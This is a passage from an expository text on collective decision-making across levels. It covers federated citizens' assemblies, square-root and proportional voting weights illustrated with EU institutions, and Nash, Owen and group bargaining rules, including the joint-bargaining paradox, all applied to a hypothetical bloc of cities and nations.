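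Keeping bargaining positions secret is a harder problem. If A1's delegate learns that A2 would settle for 2 million, it has little reason to offer much more. A2 might therefore claim to need 4 million, and A3 might claim 2.5 million. Together they would ask for 6.5 million, more than A1 would pay, and a deal that could have benefited everyone would fail. The danger is greater if D obtains the bloc's list, since D could offer whichever acceptable deal suits it best.

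A trusted program could collect the figures privately and report only whether a deal exists. But if A1 could keep submitting new figures, ten yes-or-no answers would reveal the other cities' combined minimum to within about 6,000. Each city should therefore have very few attempts. Even then, cities would have a reason to exaggerate if their figures affected what they received.

### Sending people instead of positions

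A level can also pass up some of its members. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of people who study a question and discuss it at length before reaching conclusions. Existing assemblies have mostly worked independently. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Assemblies*, propose connecting them, with each parent assembly drawing all its members from its child assemblies. Nation A's assembly would consist of people from the assemblies of A1, A2 and A3, and the bloc's assembly of people from the three national ones.

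Every assembly has the same number of seats, *n*, and the selection should meet three constraints. The first, individual representation, requires that everyone in the population an assembly serves have the same chance of a seat, which is *n*/*N* for a population of *N* people. The other two require that each child assembly receive at least its proportional share of the parent's seats on average, and at least that share rounded down in every draw. If A1's proportional share is 33.3 seats, it can never receive fewer than 33.

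Halpern and colleagues give a simple algorithm for a tree like the bloc's. Suppose each city has 100,000 people and each assembly has 100 seats.

1. Each city selects 100 residents at random.
2. Nation A calculates each city's share of its own 100 seats, which is 33.3.
3. It rounds the shares to whole numbers by a lottery that preserves the averages. Each city gets 33 seats, and one city, chosen at random, gets the remaining seat.
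4. It fills each city's seats by drawing that many people at random from the city's assembly.
5. The bloc repeats steps 2 to 4 with the three national assemblies.

A resident of A1 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining the city's assembly. A member of that assembly has a 1 in 3 chance of joining the national assembly, and a member of the national assembly has a 1 in 3 chance of joining the bloc's. The resident's overall chance is therefore 1 in 9,000, or 100/900,000, as individual representation requires. The result also holds for cities of different sizes, because each resident of a larger city has a smaller chance of joining its assembly, but the city receives proportionally more seats at higher levels.

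The algorithm satisfies all three constraints as long as the assemblies form a tree, each person belongs to exactly one city, and every city has at least *n* people willing to serve. If only some residents sign up, the equal chances apply to them alone, and they may differ from those who don't. The guarantee of seats covers only the level directly below each assembly. Nation A always has at least 33 seats in the bloc's assembly, but A1 has no guaranteed minimum there and would average about 11 seats, usually between 7 and 15.

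People might also want to join assemblies on particular subjects, such as one for dockworkers. Halpern and colleagues have a more complicated algorithm for regions that each have several subject assemblies, but it can leave a child assembly one seat short of its guaranteed minimum. For arbitrary networks, they do not know whether a selection that meets every constraint always exists. Their program found such a selection for all but 15 of the 6,400 networks they generated at random. It did not finish on those 15, which were among the largest.

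This design largely removes the compound-majority problem. If 22 per cent of the bloc's people support the tariff cut, wherever they live, about 22 of the assembly's 100 members will support it when they arrive. The result is less certain on close questions. If 55 per cent of the population is in favour, a random group of 100 will lack a majority in favour nearly one time in five. The discursive dilemma can also reappear inside the assembly if it votes separately on reasons and conclusions. Members could have a heavy workload, since everyone in the bloc's assembly also sits in a national and a city one. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that somebody would have to organise and pay for the system, and that their model covers a single selection, whereas real assemblies need to replace members regularly.

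The members of a federated assembly carry no instructions from their city. A2's members might change their minds after hearing A1's case, which is partly the purpose of deliberation but may be unwelcome to A2's residents. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), a proposal for governing data and AI, gives local assemblies much more control. The assemblies send delegates with mandates to a federal council and can recall them at any time. The council may coordinate but not legislate, and any assembly may leave. This arrangement could suit cities that share data, because one can withdraw while the others continue. It would not suit a common tariff, since A2 cannot keep the old rate while its neighbours adopt the new one.

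## How much weight each collective should have at the upper level

A, B and C have equal populations, so the bloc can give each nation's delegate one vote and treat all residents alike. Real unions are seldom so convenient. Germany has almost 190 times as many people as Malta, and both vote on EU laws. If each nation had one vote, a few small ones could outvote most of the union's people, but if votes were proportional to population, a large nation might never need anyone else's support. (Collectives that bargain without voting need weights of a different kind.)

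### Voting weight and voting power

A delegate's voting weight is the number of votes it casts, and its voting power is the chance that those votes change the result. A delegate can have weight but no power, as Luxembourg did in the EU's earliest years. *Voting in the European Union* recounts that France, Germany and Italy then had four votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg could therefore change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes for the proposal, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes.

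The usual measure of power is the Penrose-Banzhaf index, which the British geneticist Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and the American attorney John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965. To find a member's index, list every combination of the other members that might vote yes, and count those that fail without this member's votes but pass with them. If there are *M* members, the others can combine in 2^(*M* − 1) ways, so

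power = (combinations in which the member is decisive) / 2^(*M* − 1).

For each member of the first Council, the other five could combine their votes in 32 ways. France's vote was decisive in 10 of these combinations and Belgium's in 6, so Belgium had 60 per cent of France's power with half its votes.

The index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, as if every other member tossed a fair coin. It measures what the rules make possible, which may differ from what usually happens. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund, cites a proof that with seven or more members, a member's power can rise even as its weight falls.

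### Penrose's square-root rule

Penrose, writing about the new United Nations, wanted everyone to have equal power in a world assembly. He thought that making each nation's power proportional to its population would give "the spokesmen for large nations too much power" (quoted in Petróczy and Csató, 2026, *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*).

Take one voter in a nation of *N* people, where *N* = 2*j* + 1. Everybody votes yes or no independently, with equal probability. The voter is decisive only if the other 2*j* people split evenly, and the chance of that is

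(2*j*)! / (*j*!)² × 1/2^(2*j*) ≈ 1/√(π*j*) ≈ √(2/(π*N*)).

The first fraction is the number of ways to choose *j* supporters from 2*j* people. Dividing it by 2^(2*j*), the number of possible results, gives the probability, and Stirling's approximation for large factorials simplifies the expression. In a nation of 1 million, a voter has about 1 chance in 1,250 of being decisive. In a nation of 4 million, the chance is about 1 in 2,500, so quadrupling the population only halves the chance.

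A person can change the union's decision only if their vote decides the nation's position and the nation's vote decides the union's. The person's power is the product of these two chances. A resident's chance of deciding the nation's position falls as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the nation's population, so the nation's power in the union must rise as √*N* for people in every nation to have equal power.

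Suppose A had 1 million people, B had 4 million and C had 9 million, and a proposal needed more than half of the votes. With proportional weights of 1, 4 and 9, C holds 9 of the 14 votes and is a dictator. With square-root weights of 1, 2 and 3, a proposal needs at least four of the six votes. C holds three of them, so it has a veto, but it needs A or B to pass anything.

Weighting votes by the square root of population doesn't give these nations power in the same proportion. C is decisive in three of the four combinations that A and B can form, while A and B are each decisive in only one of the four that the other two nations can form, so the ratio of their power is 1:1:3 instead of 1:2:3. A resident of A or C has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of changing the result, but a resident of B has only a 1 in 10,000 chance. No change to the weights or the quota (the share of votes a proposal needs)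 can produce 1:2:3, because three nations can combine in too few ways.

A larger union can match power to weight much more closely. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, report that in an EU of 27 states with square-root weights, a quota of 61.5 per cent makes each state's power almost exactly proportional to its weight. For *M* states of varied sizes, they estimate the best quota at about 1/2 + 1/√(π*M*). The press named the scheme the Jagiellonian Compromise, after Życzkowski and Słomczyński's university in Kraków. The exact quota matters less than this suggests. Grimmett (2018), in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, calculated that even under a simple majority, each state's share of power would be between 0.976 and 1.045 times its share of the weight. A simple majority would also give every state more power in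 absolute terms, because close votes would be more common.

### The margin behind a delegate's vote

Another way to reach the square-root rule is to ask how many people a delegate really speaks for. Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine a proposal that 30 million Italians support and 29 million oppose. All 43 million Spaniards oppose it, and most people in Malta support it. If votes are proportional to population, Italy's minister votes yes on behalf of 59 million people and, with Malta's help, outvotes Spain. But supporters in Italy outnumber opponents there by only 1 million.

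Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, turn this idea into a formula. Let *S* be the number of yes votes in a nation minus the number of no votes. The delegate follows the majority and casts a vote *χ*, which is +1 or −1, with weight *g*. No weights can make the delegates agree with the public every time, since compound majorities remain possible. But a designer can make the delegates' total, the sum of *gχ*, as close as possible on average to the public's total, the sum of *S*. If opinion in each nation is independent of opinion in the others, the expected squared gap is a sum with one term for each nation:

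*g*² − 2*g*E|*S*| + E[*S*²].

Because *χ*² = 1 and *χS* = |*S*|, each term is smallest when *g* = E|*S*|. A delegate's best weight is therefore the nation's average margin, counted in people.

When all voters are independent, the average margin is about √(2*N*/π), and the weights again follow the square root of population. A nation of 1 million voters would typically split by about 800 votes, or 50.04 per cent to 49.96. Referendums are hardly ever that close, so the assumption of independence is unrealistic, and something must be pushing many voters in the same direction.

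### When opinion follows national lines

Kirsch and Langner's main alternative gives each nation a bias on each proposal, perhaps from its traditions or its opinion leaders. The bias *ζ* lies between −1 and 1, and each resident votes yes with probability (1 + *ζ*)/2. If *ζ* is 0.1, about 55 per cent vote yes and the margin is a tenth of the population. Across proposals, the average margin is the population *N* times the average size of *ζ*. If biases tend to be equally strong in every nation, weights should be proportional to population, and the square-root rule holds only if the bias is always zero.

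They also consider voters who influence one another, using a model that physicists developed for magnets. Below a critical strength of influence, the average margin still grows as √*N*. Above it, the whole nation tends to swing to one side and the margin grows as *N*. The square-root rule can therefore hold even when neighbours' votes are correlated, as long as the correlation is too weak to swing the whole nation.

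These results assume that opinions in different nations are independent. If a single bias affects the entire union, all the delegates vote alike and every set of weights works equally well. In *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, Kirsch and Toth (2021) studied voters who influence one another across borders as well as within them. When the influence is weak, each nation's best weight is a constant plus a part proportional to √*N*. When it is strong and the nations form two rival camps, only the difference between the camps' total weights matters. In *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021), biases are related across nations, and the best weight is a constant plus a part proportional to *N*. The constant can be negative enough to give the smallest nations negative weights. Their yes votes would then count against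 a proposal, and no government would join a union on those terms, however well the weights reduce the average gap.

Correlation also makes decisiveness a poor measure of influence. Grimmett shows that if support in a nation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, a voter's chance of being decisive is 1/*N*. If support is always around a third or two thirds, the chance falls exponentially as the population grows, and no assembly could compensate for that. Grimmett instead compares how likely a proposal is to pass in the nation when a given resident supports it and when they oppose it. The difference, multiplied by *N*, equals the average margin even when votes are correlated. This is a better basis for weights, but it measures how often people get what they want, so someone who always agrees with the neighbours can score highly without affecting anything.

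When the bloc sets a tariff, its delegates may choose among many rates instead of voting yes or no. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) analyse this case in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*. Each resident has an ideal rate, the sum of a national component and a personal one, and each delegate argues for the ideal rate of their nation's median resident. The assembly adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions, which no alternative can beat in a vote. For residents to have equal influence, the chance that a nation's delegate determines the adopted rate should be proportional to the nation's population.

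Without a national component, this again leads to square-root weights, though for a different reason. The median of a large population varies less from one question to the next, so a large nation's delegate is more often in the middle of the assembly. If one nation is four times as large as another, its delegate is in the middle twice as often, so doubling its weight gives it four times the chance of deciding the rate.

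A small national component removes this advantage. If *σ*² is the variance of the personal component and *τ*² that of the national one, the variance of the nation's median is about

π*σ*²/(2*N*) + *τ*².

For a nation of 1 million, the first term is less than two millionths of *σ*². Suppose the ideal tariffs of people in the same nation typically differ from the national average by 2 percentage points, while the national component is typically only 0.02 points. The formula then gives C about 8.9 times A's weight, close to the 9 times it would have under plain proportionality. Kurz and colleagues conclude that anyone who assumes voters are independent needs a special reason to do so.

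Their theorem applies to unions of many nations in which none dominates. In a union of three, proportional weights would still make C a dictator. If everyone within each nation agreed, C's residents would win every vote, and the others would win only when they wanted what C's residents wanted. According to the study of the IMF, maximizing total welfare in this extreme case requires proportional weights, while an egalitarian standard requires equal ones.

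### Weights that maximize welfare

Barberà and Jackson (2003), in *On the Weights of Nations*, look for the weights that produce the largest total benefit. They assume that nations' opinions are independent, and that the expected benefit to a nation when its delegate votes yes equals the expected harm when its delegate votes no. A delegate's best weight is then the expected net benefit to the nation's residents, given that the delegate votes yes. If every supporter gains as much as every opponent loses, this weight is proportional to the average margin between supporters and opponents. The choice between square-root and proportional weights therefore depends mostly on how opinions cluster within each nation.

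In Barberà and Jackson's model, each nation is made up of equal-sized voting blocs, such as farmers or union members. People in the same bloc always agree, and different blocs are independent. In one version, blocs are the same size in every nation, so larger nations have more of them. With blocs of 1 million people, A has one, B has four and C has nine. C's blocs often cancel one another out, so its weight is only about 2.5 times A's. With many blocs, weights approach the square-root rule. In the other version, every nation has the same number of blocs, and larger nations have larger blocs. Blocs then cancel out equally often in every nation, so weights are proportional to population.

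| Assumption about opinion | Best weights for A, B and C | Result if more than half of the weight wins |
|---|---|---|
| All voters are independent | 1 : 2 : 3 | C has a veto but needs a partner |
| Every bloc has 1 million people | 1 : 1.5 : 2.46 | Any two nations win |
| Every nation has the same number of blocs | 1 : 4 : 9 | C decides alone |
| Each nation has its own bias | 1 : 4 : 9 | C decides alone |
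| All nations share one bias | Any | All nations vote alike |

The same three populations can thus justify equality between nations, a veto for the largest, or a dictatorship. Equality holds only narrowly, since A and B together have a weight of 2.5 against C's 2.46.

Barberà and Jackson compared their results with two EU voting systems. The first version, with blocs of 1 million people, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the votes that the Treaty of Nice gave each state in 2000, compared with about 80 per cent for proportional weights. The draft constitution of 2003 proposed proportional weights, which would be best under the second version. Barberà and Jackson suspect that reality is somewhere between the two versions, because even Luxembourg surely has more than one bloc but probably fewer than Germany.

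Their method also gives a quota, the share of the total weight that a proposal needs to pass. If a no vote indicates *γ* times as much harm as a yes vote indicates benefit, the quota should be *γ*/(*γ* + 1). The Treaty of Nice's quota of about 74 per cent would be right for a *γ* of roughly 3, and the draft constitution's 60 per cent for a *γ* of 1.5. In the tariff talks, a quota above half would make sense if losing a factory job usually hurts more than cheaper parts help.

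Maximizing the total can leave some people worse off than others. When every nation has the same number of blocs, residents of larger nations do at least as well as those of smaller ones, and usually better.

### The EU Council and the European Parliament

About 80 per cent of EU laws now pass through the Council by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. At least 55 per cent of the states, or 15 of 27, must vote in favour, and those states must contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Abstaining counts as voting against. Blocking a proposal on population grounds requires at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy cannot do it alone, although nearly half of the EU's people live there. When a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, 72 per cent of the states must agree.

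If A, B and C used the two percentages without the four-state condition, a proposal would need the support of at least two nations with a combined population of at least 9.1 million. C could block any proposal but would need a partner to pass one, as with square-root weights. In the EU itself, large states have somewhat more power than the square-root rule would give them. The table combines Grimmett's square-root weights and the current seats in the European Parliament with figures for the EU without the United Kingdom from CEPS, a research institute in Brussels.

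| | Share of population | Share of square-root weights | Share of power in the Council | Share of seats in the Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.3% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 13.3% |
| France | 14.9% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 11.3% |

Życzkowski and Słomczyński object that the population condition favours the largest states and the condition on the number of states favours the smallest, at the expense of medium-sized ones. Penrose warned in 1952 that such a double vote would favour large countries. A few small states that want to block a law need a populous partner, and Arregui Moreno (2026) observes in *The repercussions of Brexit on EU decision making* that Brexit removed one. Small states can also block a proposal without such a partner, since any 13 states can leave it short of the 15 it needs.

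A state's formal voting power seems to affect how much EU money it receives. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023), an earlier version of Petróczy and Csató's study, cites research in which power politics explained as much as 90 per cent of states' shares of the EU budget. The effect of voting power is less visible in recorded votes. *Expanding EU majority voting is in the interest of small member states* (Müller, 2026) reports that small states were not regularly in the minority in 2025 and 2026. Hungary lost most often, followed by a group that included Spain and Germany. Müller cautions that ministers usually vote only after assembling a majority, and that a government may choose to lose for symbolic reasons. Small states could have made concessions before the vote that the record does not show.

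Seats in the European Parliament follow "degressive proportionality", meaning larger states have more seats but also more people per seat. The treaty gives each state between 6 and 96 seats. The European Parliament (2023) lists 720 seats for 2024 to 2029, with 96 for Germany and 6 for Malta, a ratio of 16 to 1. On Grimmett's population figures, the square-root rule would give about 14 to 1. Among larger states, the allocation is closer to proportional than the square-root rule would be. Germany has 4.8 times as many people as the Netherlands and 3.1 times as many seats, but would have 2.2 times as many under the square-root rule.

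But Penrose's argument applies poorly to the Parliament. Germany's minister has to cast the whole country's vote one way, while its 96 members can split 50 to 46, so a minority's views can also be represented at the upper level. If members reflect their voters well, proportional seats would give people roughly equal influence. Extra seats for small states therefore need another justification, such as the claim that peoples deserve representation as well as persons. The European Parliament's *Power Compromise* (2024) is a proposed seat formula that is meant to represent both. Extra seats also have a practical justification, since strict proportionality would entitle Malta to less than one seat. The 2023 decision on seats included a request for the Parliament to propose a permanent method by the end of 2026.

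### What a designer would have to measure

Suppose a designer has to choose the weights for software that tallies the votes of the bloc's AI delegates. Fully independent voters are so unlikely that the designer can ignore that case, and checking whether larger nations are more evenly divided than smaller ones is more useful. If surveys on thirty past trade questions showed that A typically splits 60 to 40, B 56 to 44 and C 53 to 47, the average margins would be 200,000, 480,000 and 540,000 people. With these margins as weights, any two nations could outvote the third. If all three typically split 56 to 44, the margins would be proportional to population and C would decide alone.

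The surveys have to be large. A random sample of 1,000 people from an evenly divided nation would show a margin of about 2.5 per cent by chance, which is a serious error when the real margins are small. The surveys also have to question real people, because language models that simulate residents have sometimes overstated and sometimes understated the spread of opinion within groups. The delegates' voting record cannot replace the surveys, because agents built on the same model may agree even when their nations disagree.

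The designer also needs to know how often majorities in different nations agree. Two independent nations that each favour half of all proposals would agree on about 15 of 30. If A and B agree on 28, they vote almost as one nation, and the designer cannot calculate each weight separately. To minimize Kirsch and Langner's squared gap, the designer must then solve a system of equations, one for each nation. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) and a companion paper, *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025), develop ways to estimate from voting data how strongly voters influence one another, and then to set weights.

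A collective's weight should also depend on how faithfully its delegate represents its people. Barberà and Jackson note that a delegate whose vote had no connection with its people's wishes should have a weight of zero. By the same reasoning, if a delegate misreports the majority in a tenth of votes, regardless of the margin, its best weight is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times what it would otherwise be. This weight maximizes expected welfare, but residents lose influence because their government bought poor software, so repairing the delegate would be fairer.

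The right weights may also differ by subject. Kurz and colleagues suggest that a union could use square-root weights for competition policy, where national differences may be small or unstable, and proportional weights for farming or fisheries, where geography creates more lasting differences between nations. Tariffs on machine parts look more like fisheries policy, since the factories are concentrated in particular places.

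If the bloc set each nation's weight directly from its measured margin, a government could gain votes by making its people look more united than they are. Życzkowski and Słomczyński defend the square-root rule partly because correlations differ from case to case and change over time, which makes them hard to write into a constitution. That is a good argument for a fixed formula based on population, but not necessarily for the square root. The bloc could use the surveys once, to choose how steeply weights should rise with population, and then apply the same formula to every nation.

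## How gains are divided when groups bargain as units

A bloc can vote on what it wants from a deal with an outside party, but that party can refuse to sign. How much each side gets therefore depends on bargaining, which voting weights do not determine. A city's share can vary greatly depending on whether it bargains alone, through its nation or through the bloc.

### The Nash bargaining solution

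In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from a deal that everyone must accept. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of all the parties' gains, measured from the disagreement point. In nation A, suppose A1 compensates the other two cities for the tariff cut by paying *a* million to A2 and *b* million to A3. The product is

(6 − *a* − *b*) × (*a* − 2) × (*b* − 1),

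which is largest when *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. Each city then ends up 1 million ahead.

Nash derived the rule from four axioms:

- Efficiency: no other possible deal would make one party better off without making another worse off.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get identical gains.
- Invariance: measuring a party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the deal.
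- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become impossible but the chosen one remains possible, the parties still choose it.

Only the Nash solution satisfies all four. Invariance is useful because a negotiating agent doesn't have to decide whether one city's unit of utility is worth the same as another's. The last axiom is more doubtful. Suppose a law capped A2's gain at 1.2 million. Under the Nash solution A2 would still get 1 million, although the most it could get has fallen from 3 million to 1.2 million. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that instead divides gains in proportion to the most each party could get. Under their rule, with the cap, A2 would get 0.5 million and the other two cities 1.25 million each.

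In 1930, the economist Frederik Zeuthen described a haggling process that leads to the same result as maximizing the product, as Chae and Heidhues recount in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*. Suppose A1 and D are dividing 6 million. A1 demands 4 million and D demands 5 million. A1 could give in and get 1 million, so it should hold out as long as the chance of a breakdown is below three quarters. D could give in and get 2 million, so it should hold out only if the chance is below three fifths. D is less willing to risk a breakdown, so it makes the next concession. If both care only about their average result, the concessions end at 3 million each.

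If A1 can fall back on D's port offer, worth 2 million, the three cities have a surplus of only 1 million to share. The Nash solution divides it equally, so A1 ends up with 2.33 million and the other cities with 0.33 million each. The result is different if A1 has to break off the talks itself to take the offer. Ken Binmore and two colleagues argued in 1989 that a threat to leave is credible only if leaving pays more than staying. The offer then only sets a minimum for A1's share, so A1 gets 2 million and the other cities get 0.5 million each. An offer of 0.9 million would not have affected the division.

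Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, reach a similar conclusion about joint threats. They add an axiom to Nash's and prove that a group's threat only sets a minimum for the group's combined share. If A2 and A3 could earn 1.8 million by leaving together, the split would stay equal, because it already gives them a combined 2 million. If they could earn 2.4 million, they would get 1.2 million each and A1 would get 0.6 million.

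### One share for each group

The Nash solution treats each person as a separate bargainer. In *A group bargaining solution*, Chae and Heidhues (2004) adapted it to bargainers who belong to groups. Their rule maximizes the product of everyone's gains, each raised to the power 1/*c*, where *c* is the size of that person's group. Juan Vidal-Puga independently described a bargaining procedure that leads to the same division, as Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) proved in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*.

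Suppose a deal produces one unit of gain, which the parties can divide as they like, and anyone's refusal leaves everybody with nothing. A party's share is then its exponent divided by the sum of all the exponents. The exponents within a group add up to *c* × 1/*c* = 1, so with *p* groups the sum is *p*, and each member gets

1/(*p* × *c*).

Each group receives an equal share, whatever its size, and divides it equally among its members.

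If the nine cities and D all bargain separately, each gets 1/10. If the bloc of nine cities bargains as one unit, the bloc and D each get 1/2, so each city gets 1/18.

| Who bargains with D | D's share | The nine cities' total | Each city's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate cities | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| Three separate nations | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| The bloc as one unit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/18 |

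### When one delegate can stand for a city

One of Chae and Heidhues' axioms, "representation of a homogeneous group", concerns delegation. A group is homogeneous if all its members would get the same utility if the talks failed, and if any two of them could swap results without making the deal impossible. The axiom requires that such a group do equally well if one member bargains for all of it and every member gets what that member gets. With nine identical cities, the delegate's city can gain *x* only if the other eight do too, which leaves 1 − 9*x* for D. The product *x*(1 − 9*x*) is largest at *x* = 1/18, as before.

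A2's factory workers would lose from the tariff cut, while its workshop owners would gain. Unless the council can transfer enough money between the two groups, no deal would give each group the other's result. The axiom therefore does not guarantee that one typical resident can represent the city.

The problem remains even if money moves freely, because people differ in how they feel about risk. Suppose a city has only two residents, and it is dividing one unit with D. One resident values money in proportion to the amount. The other values it by its square root, and so is more anxious to avoid a breakdown. The group rule gives the bold resident 2/7, the cautious one 1/7 and D 4/7, for a city total of 3/7. If the delegate assumed that both residents were bold, the city would get 1/2, and if it assumed that both were cautious, the city would get 1/3. Neither resident is a good model for the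 city. (A city might prefer the bolder delegate for that very reason.)

In their study of parallel bargaining, Chae and Heidhues build a group's preferences from those of its members instead of taking them from a typical member or an appointed agent. They warn that the group's preferences may not correspond to any utility function. If they don't, a mandate that gives A2's delegate a single score for each deal could misrepresent the city, even if the council measured every resident's preferences correctly.

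### Adding the third level

The group rule has two levels, members and groups, but the bloc has cities inside nations inside the bloc. The obvious extension repeats the rule. The bloc and D get 1/2 each, each nation gets a third of the bloc's share, and each city gets a third of its nation's share:

1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18.

This equals the earlier result only because every nation has the same number of cities. If the nations had one, three and five cities, each nation would still get 1/6. The city in the first nation would get 1/6, each city in the second 1/18, and each city in the third 1/30. A rule that ignored the nations would give each of the nine cities 1/18.

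A separate branch of game theory supports the extra step. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a group's earnings by imagining that its members arrive one at a time, in random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds. The Shapley value is a member's average over all the orders. Guillermo Owen's 1977 version allows only orders in which members of the same subgroup arrive one after another. In the deal with D, nobody earns anything until everyone has arrived, so the last to arrive receives the whole unit. With ten separate parties, each has a 1 in 10 chance of being last. If the nine cities must arrive together, the bloc is last half the time, and each city is last 1 time in 18.

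Winter's *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (1989) extended Owen's value to groups within groups. For a deal that needs everyone, the formula in Besner's *Weighted Shapley levels values* (2017) splits each larger unit's share equally among its members. A1 is one of three cities in nation A, which is one of three nations in the bloc, which is one of two negotiating parties, so A1 gets 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/18. The same formula gives 1/6, 1/18 and 1/30 in the unequal case.

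Winter's value therefore supports the third level when the gain is money that the parties can divide freely. For other gains, the natural extension is to raise each city's gain to the power 1/(cities in its nation × nations in the bloc). Bergantiños and colleagues proved that several extensions of Owen's value agree with the group rule in bargaining problems, but only for two levels, so the three-level rule with exponents is a reasonable guess.

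### The joint-bargaining paradox

Bargaining as a bloc cuts each city's share from 1/10 to 1/18, a loss of 44 per cent. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi pointed out that people can do worse bargaining as a group than alone. This is surprising because people usually form unions and alliances to become stronger.

Chae and Heidhues explained the Harsanyi paradox by saying that a group replaces its members' separate "rights to talk" with a single one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines this right as the right to make a proposal. In one of the procedures that Bergantiños and colleagues study, a lottery picks a group, with equal chances for each, and then picks one of its members to propose a division. If everyone accepts, the talks end. If anyone refuses, the talks have a small chance of collapsing, and otherwise the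 lottery starts again.

Suppose the chance of collapse is 10 per cent. A party that refuses can expect 90 per cent of its average share, so the proposer offers the others exactly that much and keeps the rest. The rest is 90 per cent of the proposer's own average share plus the 0.1 that a refusal would have put at risk. If A1's chance of proposing is *μ* and its average share is *s*, then

*s* = 0.9*s* + 0.1*μ*, so *s* = *μ*.

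A party's average share thus equals its chance of being the proposer. A1's average share is 1/10 when everyone bargains separately, but 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18 when the bloc bargains as one group. Bergantiños and colleagues found the same division in a procedure that resembles a chain of delegates. Each group first agrees on a proposal internally, and a lottery then chooses between the groups' proposals.

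Vidal-Puga's remedy is to choose each group's proposal with probability proportional to the group's size. The bloc then proposes nine times in ten, and every city keeps its 1/10. *Balanced per capita contributions and levels structure of cooperation* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) develops a version for several levels that weights each unit by its size. Here it gives each city 1/10 even if the nations have one, three and five cities. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of rules in which a group of *c* members has bargaining power proportional to *c*^*α*, where *α* is a constant. Size makes no difference if *α* is 0, power is proportional to size if *α* is 1, and values in between give intermediate rules. With *α* = 1/2, the bloc has three times D's power, so it gets 3/4 and each of its cities gets 1/12.

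Weighting by size also has problems. D would get only 1/10, and could fairly reply that it has nine cities too. If the rule counted them, D would get 1/2 again. A group could also gain by adding members who contribute nothing. In Vidal-Puga's example, two people must agree in order to share one unit, and the second is joined by a partner whose consent nobody needs. The first person's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, while the second gets 7/12 and the partner 1/12. Vidal-Puga defends this result on the grounds that someone who must check with a spouse may bargain from a stronger position, because the other side has two people to convince. But the other side has little reason to concede more because of a partner whose consent it doesn't need, and A1 could exploit the rule by giving each of its boroughs a delegate.

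Giving every group an equal share has the opposite fault, because it rewards groups for splitting up. If nation B became three nations of one city each, the bloc would have five nations, and each of B's cities would get 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10 instead of 1/18. Vidal-Puga considers Owen's value suitable when outside circumstances fix the groups, as in tariff talks between countries. A2 cannot choose whether to belong to nation A, so it cannot respond to the paradox by leaving, but it still loses from being in a group.

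### When bargaining as a group pays

The paradox depends heavily on the assumption that each city can stop the whole deal. In many negotiations, D could make a separate agreement with each nation. Suppose each agreement would produce a third of a unit, whether or not D reached the others. D and the nation would split it equally, so each nation would get 1/6, the same as when the bloc bargains as one. No nation would lose by joining the bloc, because none would be giving up a veto over the whole deal.

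Joining can increase the members' gains if D can play them off against each other. Suppose D needs one port. A deal to use either A1's or B1's produces one unit of gain, and a second port adds nothing. The Shapley value gives D 2/3 and each city 1/6. If the two cities bargain as one, Owen's value gives D 1/2 and each city 1/4.

Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, likewise found that forming a group does not benefit its members in "pure" bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but may benefit them in other situations. Vidal-Puga discusses a case from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis that shows how sensitive this effect can be. Two partners bargain with a third party over a total of 5.19. Each partner could earn 1 alone, and the third party could earn 2.69 alone. The partners can earn 2.5 together without the third party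 if they share all their information, but only 2 if private information makes them distrust each other.

| What the partners can earn together | Each partner's share, bargaining separately | As one unit | As one unit, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.219 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.167 |

Partners gain from bargaining as a unit when they are useful to each other outside the deal, and lose slightly when they are not. With weights based on size, they gain in both cases. Vidal-Puga (2012), the published version of the same paper, reports that size weights remove the paradox in all convex games, in which a party adds more value the larger the group it joins.

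Groups can also gain by conducting several negotiations at once. Chae and Heidhues' work on parallel bargaining began with American cable television, where local operators bargained with local broadcasters in separate markets. If two operators merge, the merged company can be bolder in each negotiation, because it counts on the other contract if talks break down and because its owners share the risk of a breakdown.

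Suppose cities A1 and B1 are each negotiating a terminal contract worth one unit with a different shipping line. Suppose also that both cities value money by its square root, while the lines are indifferent to risk. By Nash's rule, each city gets 1/3 of a unit. If the cities form a joint port authority and divide its income equally, each gets about 0.46. This advantage depends on attitudes to risk and could disappear if the cities were also indifferent to it.

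If each member of a bloc can veto the final deal, the bloc may keep some of the bargaining strength its members would have if they negotiated separately. But those vetoes can prevent a deal as well as improve it.

### Further agreements between groups

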